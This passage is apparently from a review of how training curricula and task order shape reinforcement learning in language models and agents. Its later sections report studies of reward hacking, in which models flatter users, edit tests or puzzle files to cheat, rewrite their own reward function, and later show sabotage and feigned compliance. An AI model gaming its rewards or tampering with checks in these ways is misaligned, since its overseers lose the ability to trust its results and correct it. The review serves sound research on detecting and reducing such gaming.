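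They built a small world so that they knew everything the model had been trained on. Its stories describe objects that change hands, break and get repaired, mixed with facts about who is related to whom. A question might ask who holds the chess piece at the end, or which event is missing from the story. Difficulty has two dimensions. *Depth*, from 1 to 10, is the number of events that affect the object in question. *Complexity*, from 1 to 6, sets how many other people and objects appear in the story and how often they interact.

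The model had 107 million parameters and was first trained to predict text on 3.2 million easy stories, with depths up to 4 and complexities up to 2. It was then trained with GRPO on 220,000 tasks, the same total for every schedule. In the complexity experiment, one schedule mixed all six levels. Another moved from levels 1 and 2 to levels 3 and 4 and then to 5 and 6, a third used the same blocks in reverse, and a fourth used one level at a time. The depth experiment followed the same plan. An answer counted as correct only if the conclusion and every step of the reasoning were right.

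| | Lead of mixed training over easy-to-hard | Lead of mixed training over hard-to-easy |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity in three blocks | 3.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Depth in three blocks | 6.1 points | 4.3 points |

The leads are in percentage points of first-attempt accuracy. When the model had 128 attempts at each question, training on mixed depths still beat easy-to-hard training by 3.2 and 6.8 points, so inconsistency alone doesn't explain the staged models' lower scores. Splitting the easy-to-hard schedule into more blocks made the results worse. The largest gap was on questions about missing events, where mixed training beat the three-block schedule by 10 points.

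Order did affect which skills the model retained. Training favoured whichever stories came last, the hard ones in an easy-to-hard schedule and the easy ones in the reverse. Zhu and colleagues call this a recency effect, because no later updates overwrite the last ones. When they filled 20% of each later block with tasks from earlier blocks, the model improved mainly on the easier stories, where forgetting is greatest under an easy-to-hard schedule. On this evidence, the order changes which tasks the model does well on without expanding their range.

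None of the staged schedules has the last-stage guarantee, though. The target was the whole range of stories, but the easy-to-hard schedule ended on the hardest third. A policy that could no longer handle the easy stories could still be optimal there, just as a maze agent trained only from the north entrance can be useless from the south. So the experiment shows what happens when a curriculum stops before the true task, but it is weaker evidence on whether order would still matter after a last stage on the full mix.

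This also leaves open whether early tasks act as scaffolding for later ones. The reversed schedule supports the recency account well, because it produces the opposite pattern. But starting with easy stories could help a model learn the hard ones and still leave it worse overall, if it gained less on the hard stories than it lost by forgetting the easy ones. Separating these two effects would require comparing the easy-to-hard model with one trained only on the last block, for the same number of updates.

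Zhu and colleagues trained only one model per schedule, so their confidence intervals of about 0.4 points either way account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs. They warn against treating gaps of a few points as a firm ranking. They tested the schedules only at 107 million parameters. They object to earlier studies that reported gains from curricula, including Parashar and colleagues', partly because those studies did not hold the total amount of training fixed.

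### Two studies in which easy-to-hard did better

Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using three random seeds and four methods:

- *Standard* training used all 7,473 problems without any selection.
- A *static* curriculum went through the same problems once, from easiest to hardest as the untrained model had found them.
- A *fixed-medium* curriculum trained only on problems that the model currently solved three to five times out of eight.
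- A *staged* curriculum moved through five overlapping bands, from five to seven correct answers down to one to three. It moved on when accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving.

| Training | Test accuracy, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|
| Standard | 64.4% ± 0.3 |
| Static, easy to hard | 65.2% ± 0.2 |
| Fixed medium | 64.5% ± 0.2 |
| Staged, at the end of the fourth band | 65.9% ± 0.8 |
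| Staged, after 100 updates in the fifth band | 64.1% ± 0.5 |

Li and colleagues stress the rise up to the fourth band and the fall after it, which occurred with all three seeds. Some progression towards harder problems works better than staying at medium difficulty, but too much undoes the gain.

The differences are small. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, and at its best point the staged curriculum solved about 19 more than standard training. Its lead over the static curriculum was three, five and 19 problems across the three seeds. The comparison is also uneven in both directions. The first three rows give each run's highest test score, which inflates their results. The staged runs chose their checkpoints without using the test and had about 9% fewer training problems, but the fourth band is identifiable as the best place to stop only because the fifth turned out worse. Continuing into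 the fifth band would have left the staged curriculum slightly below standard training.

The static curriculum row is the most informative about the effect of order, because this curriculum changed only the sequence of problems. It used the same problems as standard training, once each, with the same reward. It solved ten or eleven more problems than standard training with every seed. The effect is modest and may be partly due to how Li and colleagues picked the best score from each run, but it is in the opposite direction to Zhu and colleagues' result.

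Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit in *REASONING GYM*, a library of programs that generate practice problems and check the answers. They trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model to spell words backwards. One started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its performance over 20 training steps exceeded 70%. The other practised on all lengths from the beginning. After one pass through the data, they tested both on 500 new words of every length. The curriculum model did better, both overall and on the longest words.

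The kind of task may explain much of the disagreement. Spelling a ten-letter word backwards uses every skill that a three-letter word needs, so a model that ends on long words has little chance to forget the short ones. In Zhu and colleagues' setting, the blocks seem to interfere with each other more. They allow that a curriculum's benefits could outweigh the forgetting it causes if later blocks built on earlier ones and each block got enough training. The word-spelling experiment probably comes close to meeting both conditions, but it is a single narrow task and can't show that the same holds for mathematics.

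### Curricula that end on every prompt

VI-CuRL provides a different kind of test because its filter opens fully, so training ends on the same mix of prompts as training without a curriculum. Any lasting difference between the final models therefore comes from path dependence or chance. Cai and Sugiyama compared it with ordinary GRPO and three other curricula. VCRL selects prompts by how much the rewards of their answers vary, AdaRFT adjusts the difficulty to the model's recent rewards, and SENT orders the prompts in advance by how much the model's answers differ in meaning. The table shows average accuracy in percent over several tests, with rewards from a checker. Each figure averages five seeds.

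| Model and subject | No curriculum | VCRL | AdaRFT | SENT | VI-CuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 31.6 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 50.8 | 52.8 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 15.9 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 41.1 | 37.2 | 40.2 | 35.5 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, general knowledge | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 26.8 |

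VI-CuRL beat training without a curriculum in all five rows, by 1.9 to 4.9 points. The other three curricula did so in only seven of their fifteen comparisons, and on the largest model all three did worse than training without a curriculum, SENT by 5.6 points. New methods often win in their inventors' own experiments, because the inventors know best how to set them up. The mixed results of the other three are perhaps a better guide to what a designer should expect from an arbitrary prompt curriculum.

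Even VI-CuRL's gains are uneven. On the largest model, most of its lead comes from a single test, where it scored 45.0 against 37.8, and on another test it matched ordinary training. Still, a final stage of training on all the prompts did not erase the effect of the earlier selection. A network may keep using features it formed on the early prompts, as the image classifiers did, but these experiments do not identify the cause.

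The differences are far larger when there is no checker. Cai and Sugiyama tried two substitute rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. The first rewards an answer if it agrees with the majority of the model's own answers. The second is higher when the model's predictions have lower entropy, meaning they are less spread out.

| Model and subject | Before training | Majority vote, no curriculum | Majority vote, VI-CuRL | Entropy, no curriculum | Entropy, VI-CuRL |
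|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 20.3 | 0.1 | 34.2 | 4.8 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 45.2 | 41.2 | 58.6 | 47.4 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 12.6 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 1.7 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 25.2 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, general knowledge | 21.5 | 12.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 | 23.1 |

In the first row, training on the majority vote without a curriculum destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. VI-CuRL used the same starting model and reward but changed which prompts came early, and the model scored 34.2, about as good as with a checker.

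Cai and Sugiyama attribute the collapses to noisy updates, and their filter reduces the noise by starting with prompts on which the model is confident. The rewards may also be part of the cause. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time always matches the majority vote, and if it is certain of each token, its entropy is as low as possible. Both substitute rewards therefore rate some useless policies at least as highly as a policy that is always right. If so, the curriculum started the model in a direction from which training did not reach the useless policies, at least within the length of these runs, but it did not make the good policy optimal. Longer training on all the prompts might still reach the useless ones, and by then the bound of 2L(1 − β) is zero and offers no protection.

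## Cheese in the corner and gameable tasks: equal scores, different goals

Policy invariance preserves the set of optimal policies, but if several policies tie for the best score in training, it doesn't determine which one the agent will learn.

Suppose a mouse looks for cheese on an open five-by-five grid. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The mouse starts in the bottom right corner, and during training the cheese is always in the top left corner, eight moves away. One policy takes a shortest route to the cheese, wherever it is. Another goes left as far as it can, then up as far as it can, and stays there. The reward is discounted for every move after the first, so both policies earn 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93 in training, the most any policy can earn.

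The designers then put the cheese in the top right corner, four moves from the start. The first policy now earns 0.97. The second still walks efficiently to the top left corner and earns nothing. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a *proxy goal*, one that led to much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. "Goal" here means only that the agent acts as if it were rewarded for reaching the corner.

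Neither potential-based shaping nor a reverse curriculum breaks the tie. Shaping subtracts the same amount from both policies' returns. A curriculum that starts the mouse next to the cheese and moves the starting point farther away step by step leaves both policies optimal at every stage, as long as the cheese stays in the corner.

### How often the cheese has to move

Suppose the cheese is in the top right corner in a share α of training episodes. The corner policy then scores 0.97α less than the best policy, so it is no longer optimal for any α above zero. But real training usually stops near the optimum, not at it. If training can end at any policy within 0.01 of the best score, it can still end at the corner policy until α passes about 1%.

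*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, proves a general version of this for returns between 0 and 1. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return on the true goal. If the share α of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, then some policy within ε of the best training score is optimal for the proxy goal on every level. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so it loses at most α on average. If a share β of the levels after training is distinguishing, it falls more than βC short on average there. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

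In its ideal form, training with a regret-based curriculum minimises the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, on the worst mix of levels that an adversary could choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best possible score on every mix. If the agent can see everything relevant, some policy is best on all levels and has no regret anywhere, so the minimum is zero and a policy within ε of it can't have more than ε regret on any mix. The corner policy is far from the minimum, because an adversary can put the cheese in the top right corner every time, for a regret of 0.97. The guarantee weakens if some regret is unavoidable, as in the fruit task.

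By the reweighting identity, raising the share of distinguishing levels from 0.1% to 50% has the same effect on the objective as multiplying their rewards by 500 and halving all the others. The designers haven't changed the reward function, but ignoring the cheese now lowers the mouse's expected reward by 500 times as much.

### Three tasks for a simulated mouse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on 13-by-13 mazes with randomly placed walls. In the first task, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the network received six copies of the dish's position but only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn from. In the third, the mouse collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests, so it made sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels had ten keys and three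 chests, so an agent that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting extra ones.

Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed mix. The mouse reliably learned the intended goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner task, 1% in the dish task and 10% in the task with keys. With smaller shares, it still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels it competently pursued the corner, the dish or the keys instead.

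The researchers compared this with PLR, the curriculum that replays high-regret levels, and with ACCEL, which also adds edited copies of such levels. In the corner task, agents trained with either curriculum learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. When ACCEL could compute regret exactly, it succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

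Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return on each level, which designers rarely know. The practical alternative compares the agent's recent return with the highest it has achieved on that level. In the task with keys, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Where chests are scarce, the agent seldom earns a high return by luck, so the estimate can be much lower than the true regret on those levels.

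A curriculum that selects levels for low return instead of high regret does much worse. In the corner task, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes this curriculum stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. No policy can earn anything in such a maze, and the agents did poorly even on ordinary levels.

Longer training helped somewhat. In the dish task, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

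Whether training produced the wrong goal also depended on how easily the network could detect the dish. When the network received the dish's position only once, all methods were fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies of that position made ordinary training much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish, although the copies added no information and did not change the optimal policies.

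Ordinary training used the correct reward and the same mix of levels throughout, so no early stage could have misled the agent. Yet it usually needed more of the distinguishing levels than the curricula, which distorted the mix. These results favour curricula, but the curricula helped by changing how much each level counted, which is not the usual argument for them.

They could do this only if they had distinguishing levels to work on. PLR can replay only levels that it has already drawn, so it can't help if the mix contains none. ACCEL succeeded even then, but only when its edits could move the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests.

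### When the reward is wrong

All of this assumes that the reward is reliable on the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in such unusual cases.

Suppose that on a few levels a faulty program gives more reward for a shortcut than for doing the task. An agent that does the task properly then has regret on those levels, so a regret-based curriculum will keep selecting them until the agent takes the shortcut. If the curriculum estimates regret from the highest past return, a single accidental use of the shortcut is enough to make it favor that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from how the method chooses levels.

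Potential-based shaping would leave the shortcut's lead over honest work intact too. A method that preserves the final objective also preserves its mistakes.

With pass-or-fail rewards, an honest policy and a dishonest one can get the same score, as the two mouse policies did. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards as compressed versions of what designers want, so they give the same score to behaviours that designers would rate very differently. For example, a flawed reward might score a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally.

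OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. As long as the grader scores correctly, such a model can be indistinguishable from one that simply tries to do the task. OpenAI notes that, without special prompting, training checkpoints of several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

### A sequence of gameable tasks

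*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested what happens when the early tasks reward gaming. The researchers trained language-model assistants on a sequence of tasks whose rewards the models could earn without doing what the designers wanted. The sequence began with mild gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and moved on to more serious forms. The researchers then tested the models on held-out tasks where the models could interfere with the reward itself.

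Some models rewrote their own reward function without ever having been trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate below 1% on the held-out tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, success at the earlier, easier forms of gaming made the later ones more likely. Neither retraining the models not to game nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

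This was a curriculum in Narvekar and colleagues' broad sense, in which every task has its own reward. The early rewards were deliberately faulty, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary curricula teach tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* notes that such conditions may not arise naturally, and that a rate below 1% reflects how rarely the behaviour spread by itself. Correcting the objective later did not fully remove what the early tasks had taught, and this result is more relevant to curricula in general. Networks in other experiments similarly kept features from their early training.

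### How far gaming spreads

Studies from 2025 and 2026 agree fairly well that gaming learned on one task can carry over to similar ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that it carried over in both directions between two quite different tasks. Training a model to game programming tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming programming tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

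In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models learned to find loopholes in systems of rules. Models trained only on historical regulations found more of the loopholes in two unfamiliar collections than models trained directly on those collections. Only the best checkpoint led by more than 15 percentage points.

The evidence that gaming leads to broader misconduct is less consistent. Wang and colleagues describe two studies that found some evidence of this. In one, models trained on low-stakes examples of gaming sometimes misbehaved in unrelated ways. In the other, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, models that learned to game programming tasks in a realistic training setup later showed behaviours such as sabotage and feigned compliance.

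In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues compare their reward-hacking model with the checkpoint they trained it from. The checkpoint never made unauthorised cyberattacks, which they take as a sign that learning to game rewards plausibly caused the later misconduct.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports weaker results. Models that had learned to game rewards scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment. The paper then tested for subtler deception and concluded that gaming does cause some misaligned behaviour.

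Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic experiment with four openly available models. When the prompt described the possible exploits but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to game the reward under most settings. Their average misalignment across several tests stayed low in most runs, and a single test often accounted for much of it. In one run, the rate on that test was 65%, while the average was 12.8%. In another version, the largest model became less misaligned.

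So designers have good reason to expect gaming to spread to similar tasks. Whether it leads to worse conduct seems to depend on the model and on training details that these studies have not identified.

### Whether a curriculum adds anything to exploit

Curricula that only move the starting point or choose among existing tasks add no new reward for an agent to exploit, so they can't create the kind of loop in which the bicycle agent kept earning a bonus for progress. This defense of curricula doesn't cover the gameable sequence, because each early task in it brought its own reward.

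But a curriculum can also affect whether and when an agent finds a flaw already in the reward. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested this in *SimHack* with small language models that learned to solve programming problems. Code earned 0.5 for compiling, plus 3 for passing either the full set of tests or a weaker check that the model could exploit, so an honest solution and a successful exploit both earned 3.5. The researchers recorded the *onset* of gaming, the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers were exploits.

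Changing only the order of the problems shifted the onset considerably. It came earlier when problems went from easy to hard than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that honest solutions become rare when hard problems are concentrated late in training, so exploits face less competition.

The advantage formula of GRPO, the algorithm they used, shows how this could work. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem, all of which compile, and one is an exploit. If the other 15 are wrong, the exploit gets an advantage of about 3.9. If eight of the others are honest solutions, it gets only about 0.9, because they earn the top reward too. The exploit is therefore reinforced more than four times as strongly on the harder problem, even though its reward is the same.

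Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts how gaming spreads from one problem to another, and used it to select four promising problem orders. In real training runs, gaming became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, which included a random order and the easy-first order. Before that point, the models also solved about 5% more problems honestly. The researchers chose the orders before training on them, so the delay doesn't come from picking the luckiest runs. The reward was the same throughout, so exploits still earned as much of it, but designers could train longer before having to stop.

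An early stage can have an even larger effect without using any reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as a small program and its test, and let them edit both files. The reward depended on whether the test passed. Of eight models trained directly on this reward, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then had the other models start by imitating 15,599 solutions from a stronger model. About 1.2% of those solutions, or fewer than 200, were cheats that had passed the researchers' filter because it relied on the same faulty test. After this stage the models still hardly ever cheated. But once they trained on the reward, several learned to cheat, and two reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Another model of similar size never learned to. The models that learned to cheat also cheated on programming problems from outside the experiment.

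Khalifa and colleagues also kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were cheats. One model ended up cheating about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, and a larger share only made it reach that rate sooner. Another ended up cheating about 19% of the time with 5% cheats and around half the time with larger shares, so its path dependence persisted to the end of training. Each model's final reward was the same for every share.

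The reply is therefore correct about the reward but barely addresses the outcome. When honest work and cheating earn the same reward, the early stages of the curriculum can help determine which one the model learns, and a well-chosen order of tasks can favour honest work.

Curricula that adapt to the agent's success have a further weakness, because a faulty reward also distorts the schedule. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical rule that raises a task's difficulty when the success rate is above a target and lowers it when the rate is below. If the reward counts an exploit as a success, a model that games the easy version moves on to the harder one without learning the task.

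The paper adds a safeguard for tasks judged by another model. If the judge's scores keep rising while an independent score stays flat, the curriculum withdraws the task until a person has reviewed it. The independent score can come from an expert or from a second judge that isn't used in training. The safeguard depends on having such a score, and designers who could get one for every answer would probably have made it the reward.

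Anthropic has been fixing or removing faulty training tasks, but wrote in September 2026 that reducing this kind of gaming gets harder as models advance.
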